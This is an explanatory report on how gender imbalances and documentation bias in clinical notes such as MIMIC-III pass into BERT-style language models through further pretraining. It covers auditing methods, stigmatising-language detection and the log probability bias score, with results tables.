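# Gender bias in clinical notes and its transfer to language models through further pretraining

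## Clinical notes, language models and further pretraining

Clinical notes are the free text that clinicians write about patients, such as discharge summaries, nursing notes and radiology reports. Since 2019, researchers have trained language models (programs that assign probabilities to words) on large collections of these notes, usually by continuing an existing model's training on hospital text. The model learns the abbreviations and habits of clinical writing, as well as which gender tends to appear alongside which condition. Some of those pairings have less to do with medicine than with who was in the hospital or how staff wrote about them.

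### What is in a clinical note

Hospitals keep part of each record in structured fields, such as billing codes and laboratory values, and the rest in prose. Physicians prefer prose for its flexibility, and He, Frei and Schmitt (2026) estimate in *The Word and the Way* that it makes up as much as 40 percent of the data in current hospital systems. Outsiders find this prose hard to read because it contains misspellings and many ambiguous abbreviations. For example, "RA" can mean right atrium or rheumatoid arthritis, according to Naseem, Dunn and colleagues (2022) in *Benchmarking for biomedical natural language processing tasks with a domain specific ALBERT*. Irany and Akwafuo (2026) note in *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* that the style is also telegraphic and that conventions differ between institutions.

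Clinical notes are full of gender words. In *Hurtful Words*, the central experiment on the subject, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) modelled their test sentences on real notes. One reads "this is a 50 yo [blank] with a hx of heroin addiction", where the blank is for a gender word, "yo" means year-old and "hx" means history. A real note might have "50 yo M" there. The sentences that follow use pronouns throughout, and may include "Mr" or "Mrs" or mention a husband or wife. Before researchers may use such notes, software removes names, telephone numbers, addresses and dates, but it leaves the pronouns because they don't identify anyone.

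### MIMIC-III

Privacy rules keep most hospital notes inside the hospital, so researchers have relied for a decade on one exception, the MIMIC-III database. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) released it with the paper *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*. It contains records from the intensive care units of a single Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, from 2001 to 2012. The database covers 38,597 adults (aged 16 or over) and 7,870 newborns, and includes about 2 million notes. Anyone may apply for access after taking a course on research with human subjects and signing an agreement not to identify patients.

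The patients are very sick and mostly older, with a median age of 65.8 years. Most are men. Of all admissions, 11.5 percent ended in death in the hospital, and heart or circulatory disease was the main diagnosis in more than a third of stays. A model trained on the notes learns how the staff of one hospital wrote about such patients, in some cases a quarter of a century ago. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), which uses MIMIC-III, acknowledges that the data may not reflect other institutions or current practice, and that the notes are noisy, incomplete and "shaped by documentation behavior".

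The dataset is nonetheless still widely used, and *A visual large language foundational model for medical image recognition* (2026) describes it as one of the most widely adopted corpora for training medical language models. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, comes from the same hospital. Short of German hospital text, He and colleagues had English MIMIC-IV notes machine-translated, and these supply about 40 percent of the words in their German training corpus. In *BioClinical ModernBERT*, Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) gathered 20 clinical datasets from several countries to end the reliance on one institution. By their token counts (a token is a word or piece of a word), the two MIMIC collections still make up more than 97 percent of the clinical text. Anyone auditing a clinical model therefore needs the size of each training source as well as the list of sources.

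### How a model learns from hidden words

Most of the models discussed here are based on BERT, which Google researchers published in 2019. BERT is a masked language model, which means it learns by filling in blanks. In the sentence "82 yo woman with a hx of htn, admitted with chest pain", the training program might hide "htn", which stands for hypertension. The model then uses the words on both sides of the gap to give a probability to each of the roughly 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct word. A probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of 1.6, while a probability of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.2. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty and moves on to the next blank. Designers typically hide between 15 and 30 percent of the tokens.

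Now suppose the hidden word is "woman". Nothing else in the sentence settles the patient's gender, so the model can only play the odds. Suppose a share *q* of comparable sentences in the training text have "man" in that place and the rest have "woman", and leave other words aside. If the model gives "man" the probability *p*, its average penalty is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

and this is smallest when *p* equals *q*. With "man" in 60 of every 100 such sentences, the best available answer is 0.6. The training procedure therefore rewards a model for matching the gender proportions of its text, condition by condition, and it has no way of checking whether those proportions hold outside the hospital. Real models only approximate the ideal, and they can land above or below it.

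Generative models, such as GPT, write text one token at a time. They predict each token only from the text before it, but the penalty and the incentive work in the same way.

### Further pretraining and the BERT family

Pretraining is training a language model on a large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning fits the model to a task using labelled examples, such as notes marked "readmitted" or "not readmitted". Further pretraining, also called continued, continual or domain-adaptive pretraining, comes between the two. The model continues learning to predict words, but on a new body of unlabelled text. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that further pretraining helps most when the new text differs greatly from the original, with the largest gains on biomedical text.

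BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. BioBERT started from BERT and was pretrained further on biomedical papers, using 4.5 billion words of abstracts and 13.5 billion words of full articles. SciBERT kept BERT's design but was trained from scratch on 1.14 million scientific papers, 82 percent of them biomedical. The clinical BERTs came next and were pretrained further on MIMIC notes. Two of them have nearly the same name, and *Predicting 30-day hospital readmissions using ClinicalT5* distinguishes them: Alsentzer and colleagues released general-purpose models for clinical text, the best known of which builds on BioBERT, while Huang and colleagues adapted theirs to predict which patients would return to hospital.

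Zhang and colleagues made their own clinical BERT by further pretraining SciBERT on the MIMIC-III notes. They replaced each removed identifier with a marker for its type, and they dropped outpatient notes because they could not link them to patients' demographic details. They joined short sentences into sequences of at least 20 tokens. During training they hid whole words, because a model can too easily predict part of a word when it sees the rest. They trained the model on the notes once in about 8 million short sequences and once in about 4 million longer ones. This took only four graphics cards with 12 gigabytes of memory each, which many hospitals could afford.

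### Whether training on notes still pays

Hospitals have had two reasons to train language models on their own notes. First, general training text contains hardly any hospital records, and shorthand varies between hospitals. Second, data protection rules push hospitals towards models that run on their own machines, as Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) argue for Germany in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*. Such models have to be small, so specialised training must make up for their size. General models have improved so much since 2020 that the case for training on hospital notes needs new evidence.

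The best evidence comes from *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a family of generative models called Lang1 on 80 billion tokens of notes from the NYU Langone hospitals, mixed with web text. They tested it on five hospital prediction tasks, including readmission, death in hospital and refusal of an insurance claim. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case, where guessing gives 50 percent. The Lang1 model with 1 billion parameters averaged 85.2 percent after fine-tuning. A general model seventy times larger, with a lighter form of fine-tuning, reached 80.5 percent, and DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters and no fine-tuning, reached 72.5 percent. Published medical literature was a poor substitute for notes. With only 100 labelled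 examples, Lang1 beat a model of similar size that had continued its training on biomedical text by 17.9 percentage points.

These results have several limitations. The five tests used the same hospital system's records, although Lang1 also beat a general model of its own size on MIMIC-III. Lang1's predictions were close to chance before fine-tuning. The general models it was compared with, including GPT-4o, are no longer the strongest. Lang1 was also trained from scratch, which cost about $180,000. Jiang and colleagues report that further pretraining from an open model is cheaper but levels off earlier.

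However, *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) found that general-purpose models tended to beat medical ones on its benchmarks, especially in question answering. Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models*, compared Qwen3-30B, a recent general model, with an older clinical model built on LLaMA-2. The general model scored more than 50 percent higher on average in both classification and text generation. The two models also differ in size and age, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of training on clinical notes. Still, a hospital that trains a model once and keeps it for years may do worse than one that uses the latest general release.

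Ronaghi and colleagues then measured how clinical training had shifted the older model's word probabilities and added that shift to the new model's predictions, which improved 8 of 12 scores. The shift was strong for reporting verbs, hedges and words describing a patient's state, but near zero for diagnoses and core medical terms. Words for time and demographics followed the general model, so this is not direct evidence about gender. Still, the notes had largely added a way of writing about patients. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, a companion study on German medical web pages, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern over the course of training. Judges' preference for the adapted models' answers largely reflected style. It reached 90 percent of its gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for factual knowledge. The difference,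 based on six models, fell just short of statistical significance.

Training on clinical notes is still useful for a hospital that wants predictions from its own records and has labelled outcomes for fine-tuning. For answering questions or drafting text, a current general model is probably a better starting point. In either case, models seem to pick up the style of notes easily, and that style includes differences in how clinicians describe men and women.

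### Sex and gender in the records

Sex refers to bodily characteristics, and gender refers to identity and social role. The databases do not clearly distinguish the two. Johnson and colleagues report the proportion of male patients under the heading "Gender", while Jiang and colleagues break down their results by "sex". A code of male or female does not show whether the person at the admissions desk meant sex or gender, and the two codes leave out patients who are neither male nor female.

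Clinical notes record gender through the words clinicians chose, separately from the database's two-way gender code. The words and the code usually agree, but they may not for a transgender patient. Zhang and colleagues used lists of words for men and for women to test the model's predictions, and the database code to compare how well classifiers worked for each group. Neither the words nor the code can separate an effect of biology from an effect of how people treat a patient.

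### Three things called bias

People use "bias" for three different situations that all produce the same pattern in a set of notes. The following example uses invented numbers to show this.

If a condition affects 45 percent of a group of 500 men and 35 percent of a group of 500 women, and clinicians record every case, then 225 men's notes and 175 women's notes mention it. Men's notes make up 56 percent of the total. This imbalance reflects a true difference in prevalence, so a model that learned it would have learned a medical fact.

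If the condition is instead equally common in men and women, at 40 percent, but the ward holds 560 men and 440 women, there are 224 mentions for men and 176 for women, and men again account for 56 percent. This difference comes from an imbalance in who is recorded, and the model would carry the ward's admission pattern into places where it does not apply.

If staff on that ward record the condition for 90 percent of the men who have it but only 75 percent of the women who have it, the male share of mentions rises to 60 percent. This increase comes from documentation bias, a difference in what clinicians write about patient groups that the patients' medical conditions do not explain. The bias can also appear in tone or level of detail, which counting diagnoses would not detect. *Structured Semantics from Unstructured Notes* (2025) lists institutional culture, billing practices and individual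 style among the influences on clinical narratives, and any of these could affect notes about men and women differently.

A model trained on the notes gets only the final proportion. In real hospitals, all three causes contribute to it, and they overlap. For example, if doctors miss a disease in women, the recorded prevalence already reflects that error. Zhang and colleagues expected many conditions to differ in frequency between men and women, so they warned that a gender difference in a model's predictions does not prove unintended bias. They did not try to separate the causes.

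They asked whether further pretraining on MIMIC-III notes changes how SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, associates gender with medical conditions, and whether classifiers built on the retrained model work equally well for men and women.

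## Check who is in the notes and how they are described

Before training a model on clinical notes, a team can measure how much of the text is about men and how much is about women, overall and for each condition, and compare how clinicians describe the two groups. Both checks take little effort compared with training, and they give the team a baseline for the finished model.

### Count patients, notes and words

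The team should count patients, notes and words separately, because a patient who stays two months leaves far more text than one who stays two days. In MIMIC-III, men make up similar shares of patients and notes. Johnson and colleagues report that 55.9 percent of adult patients were male. Markowitz (2022), in *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, analysed 1,851,281 of the notes, containing 502 million words, and found that 56.6 percent of those notes were about men. That figure is a share of notes, not words, so a team training on MIMIC-III would still need to count the words for each gender.

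A poster by Zhang and colleagues gives a higher male share for the same adults, 58.7 percent. In the paper that the poster summarises, 58.7 percent is the share of men among patients with heart disease, so the poster may contain a copying error. Johnson and colleagues' figure is safer to use because they built the database.

The overall gender split can also hide an opposite majority within a racial group. In Markowitz's count, men account for 61.9 percent of the notes about Asian patients, but women account for 54.7 percent of the notes about Black patients.

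The count by condition matters most for a language model. Zhang and colleagues searched the discharge notes for words belonging to eight topics, then calculated the share of matching patients who were men. Men make up 55.9 percent of all adults in the database, so the last column of the table divides the odds that a matching patient is male by the odds for all adults. For HIV this is (64.6 ÷ 35.4) ÷ (55.9 ÷ 44.1), or 1.44, which means the topic came up about 44 percent more often per man than per woman.

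| Topic in the discharge notes | Men among matching patients | Rate in men relative to women |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | 64.6% | 1.44 |
| Heart disease | 58.7% | 1.12 |
| Addiction | 57.4% | 1.06 |
| Analgesics (painkillers) | 56.9% | 1.04 |
| Diabetes | 56.3% | 1.02 |
| Hypertension | 55.8% | 1.00 |
| "Do not resuscitate" orders | 51.9% | 0.85 |
| Mental illness | 48.4% | 0.74 |

Men are the majority for seven of the eight topics, but for diabetes and hypertension that is only because the database contains more men. "Do not resuscitate" orders also have a male majority, but the rate was higher among women. An auditor will need both columns later to compare with the model's scores. The counts are rough because a word search also picks up notes that rule a condition out or say that a relative has it, so someone should read a sample of the matches for each gender.

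### Why intensive care has more men

The male majority in MIMIC-III comes mainly from three of its five intensive care units. Men made up 65.5 percent of admissions to cardiac surgery recovery, 60.7 percent in trauma and 57.9 percent in coronary care, compared with 52.4 percent in the surgical unit and 51.6 percent in the medical unit. Based on Johnson and colleagues' admission counts, the two cardiac units and the trauma unit took 44 percent of admissions but account for 84 percent of the surplus of men over women.

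The imbalance also seems to arise at admission to intensive care. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* covers the same Boston hospital in later years, when women made up 52.2 percent of all hospital admissions but only 44.2 percent of intensive care admissions. Intensive care patients are older and far sicker than other patients, so the drop does not by itself show unequal treatment.

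Part of the explanation is that men and women arrive with different emergencies. *Age-related sex differences in intensive care treatment and outcomes* (Hägglöf, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) covers 303,875 patients from all 81 Swedish intensive care units, 57.2 percent of them men. Trauma was a reason for admission for 11.2 percent of the men and 6.0 percent of the women, and two thirds of the cardiac arrest patients were men. Biology may also contribute. *A cohort study investigating the occurrence of differences in care* cites animal experiments in which female sex hormones lowered the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but describes the evidence on hormones as conflicting.

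Referral is another cause. *The influence of gender on ICU admittance* cites an Austrian study in which intensive care units admitted more men even though the women were more severely ill. It also cites a 2012 study in which ambulance crews and doctors sent fewer severely injured women than men to trauma centres, although their injuries were comparable. *Postoperative adverse events after spinal surgery* reports that women were much less likely than men to go to intensive care after the operation, even after adjustment for age, diagnosis and type of procedure. The women had no more complications or deaths within 30 days than the men, so the hospital may have given some men intensive care they did not need.

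Patients' own wishes can also contribute to gender differences in the notes. *Timing matters*, which covers 654,660 intensive care stays in Switzerland, found that 12.0 percent of women and 8.6 percent of men already had limits on their treatment at admission. The women's records more often documented the patient's wishes. This fits the higher rate of "do not resuscitate" orders per woman in MIMIC-III. Some women may also decline intensive care altogether.

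Underdiagnosis is harder to establish. Veenhuizen and O’Malley (2026), in *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders*, reviewed 41 studies and found that women with heart conditions more often received drugs, while men more often received procedures such as bypass surgery. Bypass patients then go to the cardiac surgery recovery unit, which has the largest share of men. One Swedish study in the review found that women with a heart attack waited longer than men between first symptoms and an electrocardiogram. *Socioeconomic gradients in admission to coronary or intensive care units among Australians* cites research in which women with chest pain sought help later than men and were less likely to enter a specialised unit.

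Zhang and colleagues note that the male majority among heart patients in MIMIC-III is consistent with earlier findings that doctors underdiagnose heart disease in women. The same majority would appear if more men than women in Boston had severe heart disease. We cannot tell from the admission counts which explanation is correct, and the evidence for underdiagnosis comes from other hospitals.

### Word use in 1.8 million notes

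Markowitz carried out the largest comparison of how the MIMIC-III notes describe men and women. The study used LIWC, a program that sorts words into categories from a fixed dictionary and reports each category as a percentage of a note's words. Drawing on research on stereotypes in medicine, Markowitz predicted that clinicians would use more emotion words and more impersonal pronouns, such as "it" and "who", about women, and more body words about men. Markowitz takes impersonal pronouns as a sign of psychological distance. The study also explored the use of "cognitive processing" words, such as "perhaps" and "although", which suggest that the writer is working through a problem. A second exploratory measure scored analytic style, which rises with articles and prepositions.

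The statistical models adjusted for ethnicity, diagnosis, patient, hospital stay and the staff member who wrote the note. All three predictions held, and every gender difference was statistically significant. The last column of this table gives the differences as word counts, based on the average note length of 271 words.

| Measure | Men | Women | Difference in 100 notes about women |
|---|---|---|---|
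| Positive emotion words | 2.13% | 2.15% | about 5 more |
| Negative emotion words | 1.39% | 1.41% | about 5 more |
| Body words | 1.90% | 1.86% | about 11 fewer |
| Impersonal pronouns | 0.70% | 0.71% | about 3 more |
| Cognitive processing words | 4.63% | 4.67% | about 11 more |
| Analytic style score | 92.88 | 92.80 | (not a word count) |

These differences are tiny. Notes about women contained about one extra emotion word for every nine notes, and gender and ethnicity together explained less than 0.06 percent of the variation in every measure. Notes about men and women also shared 48 of their 50 most frequent content words. With 1.8 million notes, almost any difference will pass a significance test, so an auditor should look at the size of the difference instead.

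It is also unclear what the categories measure in hospital notes. In Markowitz's examples, the program counted "pain" and "grimacing" as negative emotion, although a nurse who writes them after heart surgery is recording symptoms. It counted "lead" as a cognitive processing word in reports on electrocardiograms, where a lead is a recording of the heart's electrical activity from one angle. Many of the notes are brief test reports whose writers may never have met the patient.

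Markowitz argues that the results do reflect bias, because they match earlier research and because everyday bias is usually subtle and accumulates. Markowitz also acknowledges other explanations, such as clinicians echoing the way patients talk, and notes that the data do not include the gender of the staff. In one pair of notes, the same caregiver described a man as "pleasantly confused" and a woman as "extremely nervous and anxious throughout shift". This pair shows more clearly than the averages what such a difference could look like, but two chosen notes cannot show how common it is.

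The average differences hardly matter to a clinician reading a single note, but the study doesn't settle whether they matter for a language model. Averages over whole categories can hide a strong link between gender and a single word, such as "anxious", and a model learns from individual words. A team should therefore compare individual words within the same diagnosis and type of note, after removing copied passages. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) cites a finding that staff type only 18 percent of the text in inpatient progress notes and copy or import most of the rest, so one harsh sentence can appear dozens of times.

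### Stigmatising language

Stigmatising language is wording that blames patients, judges them or labels them negatively, and it can affect their care directly. Chen and colleagues cite research in which doctors who read stigmatising notes thought worse of the patient and treated the patient's pain less aggressively.

Most of the evidence concerns race. Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, found only nine studies published up to April 2022, and the differences those studies report between patient groups are racial and ethnic. In one study, the odds of having a negative description in the record, such as "agitated" or "noncompliant", were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients.

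Research on doubt has the same focus. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* describes three signs that a clinician may not believe a patient: reporting the patient's history as hearsay, putting the patient's words in quotation marks, and using words that express doubt. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* found such language in most of 54,936 admission notes, and more often in those about Black patients. But for nearly 200 years doctors have written that patients "deny" or "complain of" symptoms, so a simple count will mostly find routine phrasing. It is more useful to compare how often the same phrase appears for each group.

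The few results on gender do not show a consistent disadvantage for women. Markowitz cites an analysis of 600 cases in which physicians expressed more judgement or doubt about Black patients than White patients, with no difference by gender. In the 5,043 sentences from MIMIC-IV that Chen and colleagues used, annotators marked 66.6 percent of those about men as stigmatising and 62.1 percent of those about women. Researchers picked the sentences because they contained potentially stigmatising words, so these percentages do not show how common such language is across all the notes. A hospital that wants to know how its notes describe women will have to measure it, because it cannot infer this from evidence about race.

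### What a two-category gender field hides

All the counts so far rely on the database's binary gender code. In MIMIC-IV the field is called "administrative gender", and for transgender and nonbinary patients it often records the sex assigned at birth.

In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) examined this with notes from MIMIC-IV. "Gender-expansive" is their term for patients whose identity or expression goes beyond the male and female categories, including transgender patients. They searched 331,794 notes for words such as "transgender" and "nonbinary", then read the matches to confirm that each word referred to the patient. This gave 366 notes, which they compared with 388 notes about other patients. Annotators marked three kinds of stigmatising language: doubts about credibility, remarks about not following treatment, and negative descriptions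 of behaviour. They also marked misgendering, defined as wording that conflicts with the gender identity given in the same note, but did not count necessary references to anatomy.

Misgendering appeared in 152 of the 366 notes, or 41.5 percent. When Xue and colleagues counted misgendering as stigmatising, 62.3 percent of gender-expansive patients' notes contained stigmatising language, compared with 25.5 percent of other patients' notes. When they excluded it, the figure for gender-expansive patients was still 41.8 percent. After adjustment for race, age and language, the odds of stigmatising language were 4.87 times as high for gender-expansive patients as for others with misgendering included, and 2.12 times as high without it.

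The second figure may partly reflect patients' diagnoses, because the analysis did not adjust for them. Notes about a psychiatric crisis, for instance, contain more words like "agitated" whoever the patient is. The keyword search is also more likely to find notes in which staff discussed the patient's identity, so the percentages may not hold for all gender-expansive patients. The misgendering count is more reliable because the evidence for each case is in the note.

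A count by the two-category field would show none of this. The 366 notes are about 0.1 percent of the collection, too few to noticeably change any total, and each would be counted as male or female. During further pretraining, a model would still learn from notes that refer to the same patient as "she" in one line and "he" in the next. A team can find candidates by listing notes in which the pronouns conflict with the field or with each other. Someone then has to read them, because a "he" may refer to a husband or a doctor.

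### Tools for finding biased language

The three main ways to search a large collection are counting words from a list, fine-tuning a small classifier on labelled examples, and prompting a general language model. Researchers usually score the last two by F1, which combines the share of flagged passages that are biased with the share of biased passages that the tool finds, and has a maximum of 1.

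Word lists take the least effort to use but are the least accurate option. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2026) compiles a list of 55 words that can stigmatise or flatter a patient. Three clinicians labelled 1,015 passages containing these words from obstetric notes at Mount Sinai in New York, and 275 from MIMIC-IV, as stigmatising, privileging (the paper's term for favourable wording) or neutral. They judged 54 percent of the obstetric passages and 60 percent of the MIMIC-IV passages to be neutral, so a team that only counted the words would be wrong about more than half of the passages.

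Fine-tuning worked better than prompting within one set of notes. GatorTron, a model pretrained on clinical text, reached an F1 of 0.96 on unseen obstetric passages after fine-tuning. Llama 3.3, a general model about 200 times larger, scored 0.34 with plain instructions and 0.78 when the prompt also named the word to judge. Chen and colleagues found a smaller gap on a simpler task, deciding whether a sentence was stigmatising. A classifier fine-tuned on 3,543 labelled sentences scored 0.93, and the best general model scored 0.90 with 32 labelled examples. The fine-tuned classifiers showed larger differences in accuracy by sex, age and race than the general models did with up to 16 examples per class. Stronger general models have appeared since both studies, so prompting may now score higher.

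The high scores did not carry over to other notes. When Landi and colleagues applied the obstetric version of GatorTron to MIMIC-IV, its F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.66, a loss of 31 percent, although the paper's text gives 44 percent. A version trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.80 on MIMIC-IV notes and 0.71 on the obstetric notes. Landi and colleagues attribute the drops to differences between specialties. In obstetrics, "difficult" described the extraction of a baby, whereas in MIMIC-IV it described a patient who gave a poor account of his history. But the two sets of notes also came from different hospitals, so the experiment cannot show whether hospital or specialty mattered more.

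Detectors can also work better for one patient group than another, which would distort an auditor's comparison of the groups. In tests by Xue and colleagues, a fine-tuned BERT model correctly classified 85 percent of the comparison notes but only 69 percent of those about gender-expansive patients. Its false alarm rates for the two groups differed by 43 percentage points. Their best model had a gap of 16 points, which they reduced to 7 by setting a separate threshold for each group. These gaps are imprecise because the test set had only 151 notes.

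A hospital should therefore not rely on a published detector's score. Clinicians can label a few hundred passages from the hospital's own notes, spread across specialties and genders, so that the team can measure the detector's errors for each group. The team needs those measurements to tell whether a difference between men's and women's notes comes from the clinicians or the tool, and whether editing the notes is worth considering.

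### What the notes leave out

None of these checks can find a symptom that nobody wrote down. *Medical misogyny*, an analysis of women's healthcare in the UK, draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a listener to believe a speaker less than they should. This can happen before the patient speaks, when a clinician expects an unreliable account and does not ask for one. The note then contains no account from the patient, and so no expression of doubt about one.

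In other cases the clinician records the symptom but plays it down. *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples’ experiences of suicidal ideation* describes a patient whose suicide attempt staff recorded as "impulsive", although she disagreed. A detector would probably classify the word as neutral, and a later clinician might underestimate the risk. Both works explain how information gets lost, but neither measures how often this happens to women compared with men.

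Tests that doctors do not order leave a similar gap. In one study that Veenhuizen and O'Malley reviewed, doctors checked men hospitalized with pneumonia for an underlying neurological cause more often than they checked women. If women with the same neurological problem go unchecked, it will appear in the notes as a men's condition, and the count by condition will be wrong.

A team can find some of these omissions by comparing the notes with data that do not depend on what a clinician chose to write. For example, laboratory results might show failing kidneys in a patient whose notes never mention them, and the team can check whether this happens more often with women. This works only for conditions that leave a measurable sign, so for pain or fatigue the hospital would need symptom questionnaires that patients fill in themselves.

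## Measure how further pretraining changes pronoun predictions

After counting who is in its notes, a team can measure how further pretraining on them changes a model. The most direct test is pronoun prediction. The team blanks out the gender word in a clinical sentence, records the model's probabilities for male and female words, and repeats the test after further pretraining. When Zhang and colleagues did this with SciBERT and the MIMIC-III notes, the balance shifted towards male words in all eight medical topics they tested.

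### How the notes move a prediction

Suppose a toy collection has 100 notes, 60 about men and 40 about women. Each contains one sentence of the form "this is a 60 yo [blank] with a hx of [condition]", where the blank is either "man" or "woman". The condition is hypertension in 30 notes, 21 about men and 9 about women. Before training on these notes, the model gives "man" a probability of 0.48 and "woman" 0.52 when the condition is hypertension.

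Each time the training program hides the gender word, it adjusts the model towards the correct answer in proportion to the probability the model gave the wrong word. At first, each of the 21 men's notes pushes "man" up by 0.52 units, a total of 10.9, and each of the 9 women's notes pushes it down by 0.48 units, a total of 4.3. As the probability of "man" rises, the men's notes push less and the women's notes push more. At 0.70 both totals are 6.3, and the probability stops rising. The average penalty is smallest at 0.70, which is the share of men among the hypertension notes (21 out of 30).

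In real notes, a passage of several hundred tokens usually contains other gender words, such as "she" or "Mr", that determine which pronoun fits regardless of the condition, so the condition matters mostly where those words are missing. The model also uses the same parameters for all its predictions, so male words in notes about one condition can raise the probability of male words beside another. Training may also stop before every prediction has stabilized.

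### The log probability bias score

A raw probability mixes two things: how common male words are in sentences of that kind, and how strongly the model links them to the condition. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, proposed a score that separates the two. For the toy notes, an auditor would calculate it like this:

1. Write a template, such as "this is a 60 yo [gender word] with a hx of [condition]".
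2. Fill in "hypertension", hide the gender word, and record the probability of "man". After ideal training this is 0.70.
3. Hide "hypertension" as well, and record the probability of "man" again. This is the prior, the model's preference when it has only the rest of the sentence to go on. Here it is 0.60, the share of men in the whole collection.
4. Divide the probability from step 2 by the prior and take the logarithm: log(0.70 ÷ 0.60) = 0.15.
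5. Do the same for "woman": log(0.30 ÷ 0.40) = −0.29.

As a formula, the log probability bias score of a gender word *w* is

score(*w*) = log [ P(*w* | condition visible) ÷ P(*w* | condition hidden) ].

Now suppose that 20 of the toy notes are about diabetes, 12 of them about men and 8 about women. After ideal training, the model gives "man" a probability of 0.60 beside "diabetes", the same as the prior, so the score is zero for both words. Men are the majority in the diabetes notes only because they are the majority in the toy notes as a whole, and the score removes that general majority to isolate what is specific to the condition.

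Kurita and colleagues used the name for the difference between the male and the female value, which would be 0.44 for hypertension in the toy notes. Zhang and colleagues used it for each value separately, which helps because readers can see which one changed.

There is good evidence that the score detects associations that other methods miss. Kurita and colleagues tested it on BERT with five associations that psychologists have found in people, such as men with careers and women with family. The score detected all five, while an older method, which compares the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words, detected none.

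The correction for the prior is imperfect, however. When Kurita and colleagues scored lists of character traits, BERT linked 80.0 percent of the positive traits and 78.9 percent of the negative ones more strongly to "he" than to "she". Because this preference covers good and bad traits alike, it probably has little to do with the traits. Dividing by the prior seems to leave some of the model's general preference for male words, perhaps because a sentence with two blanks is unusual input for a model. An auditor should therefore also score control conditions that have no expected link to either gender and check whether they lean the same way.

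### Testing for significance

Zhang and colleagues scored many templates for each topic and compared the male and female scores with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test takes the difference between the two scores in each pair and ranks the differences by size, ignoring sign. It then adds up the ranks separately for the differences that favour men and those that favour women. If gender had no effect on the scores, the two sums would be about equal.

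The test usually treats every pair as separate evidence. Templates that differ only in the patient's age or in an abbreviation are nearly the same sentence, so a few thousand of them can make a small difference look certain. Zhang and colleagues cite a source that describes a version of the test for grouped data, but they do not say whether they used it. Kurita and colleagues used a permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times and counts how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one. Shuffling the labels by group, with similar sentences kept together, would avoid the problem.

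### An unclear step in the published algorithm

Anyone reproducing the scores will run into a discrepancy with the algorithm printed in *Hurtful Words*. Read literally, it puts the condition into the template before calculating the prior, so the condition is never hidden. It then puts in the gender word too and calculates the probability of that word in the same position, even though the word is already in the model's input.

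Zhang and colleagues probably did not follow the printed procedure. BERT models usually give a visible word a probability close to 1, so that procedure would make almost every score positive, but many of the published averages are negative, the lowest being −1.357. In the instructions released with their code, Zhang and colleagues also describe the scores as following the procedure of Kurita and colleagues, which takes the prior from a sentence with both words hidden.

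A team that reuses the code should still confirm this in the scoring script by scoring one sentence by hand and comparing the result. It should also check how the script treats conditions with several tokens. If each token gets its own blank, "Do not resuscitate" needs at least three, and the number of blanks is a clue to what is missing. Using a single blank for the whole phrase would give a different prior.

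### The experiment with SciBERT and MIMIC-III

Zhang and colleagues trained SciBERT on the notes in two full passes (epochs), using sequences of up to 128 tokens in the first and up to 512 in the second. With 32 sequences per step in the first pass and 16 in the second, each pass updated the model about 250,000 times.

They then scored both models on the eight topics they had counted in the discharge notes. They had chosen topics where earlier research had found unequal treatment in health care, so the results do not represent medicine as a whole.

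One template is "this is a 82 yo [blank] with a discharge diagnosis of htn", and another is "[blank] has a pmh of hiv", where "pmh" means past medical history. The number of templates ranged from 256 for "do not resuscitate" orders to 18,000 for heart disease. Totals that high must come from combining a limited number of sentence patterns, ages, abbreviations and condition names.

Each pair of scores in the table gives male words first and female words second. An asterisk marks a significant difference between the two (p < 0.01). The last column shows how far the gap between male and female scores moved in favour of male words.

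| Topic | Templates | SciBERT (male / female) | After training on notes (male / female) | Shift towards male words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 3,600 | 0.129 / 0.317 | 0.616 / −1.247* | 2.051 |
| Diabetes | 3,600 | 0.100 / 0.251 | 0.205 / −0.865* | 1.221 |
| Hypertension | 10,800 | 0.413 / 0.437 | 0.440 / −0.402* | 0.866 |
| Heart disease | 18,000 | 0.204 / 0.333* | 0.264 / −0.352* | 0.745 |
| "Do not resuscitate" orders | 256 | 0.070 / 0.032 | −0.636 / −1.357* | 0.683 |
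| Analgesics | 480 | 1.295 / 2.127 | −0.077 / 0.105 | 0.650 |
| Addiction | 2,048 | 0.202 / 0.313 | 0.021 / −0.515* | 0.647 |
| Mental illness | 9,000 | −0.414 / −0.164* | 0.084 / −0.263* | 0.597 |

Before training on the notes, female words scored higher in seven of the eight topics, but the difference was significant in only two. After training, male words scored higher in seven topics, and all seven differences were significant.

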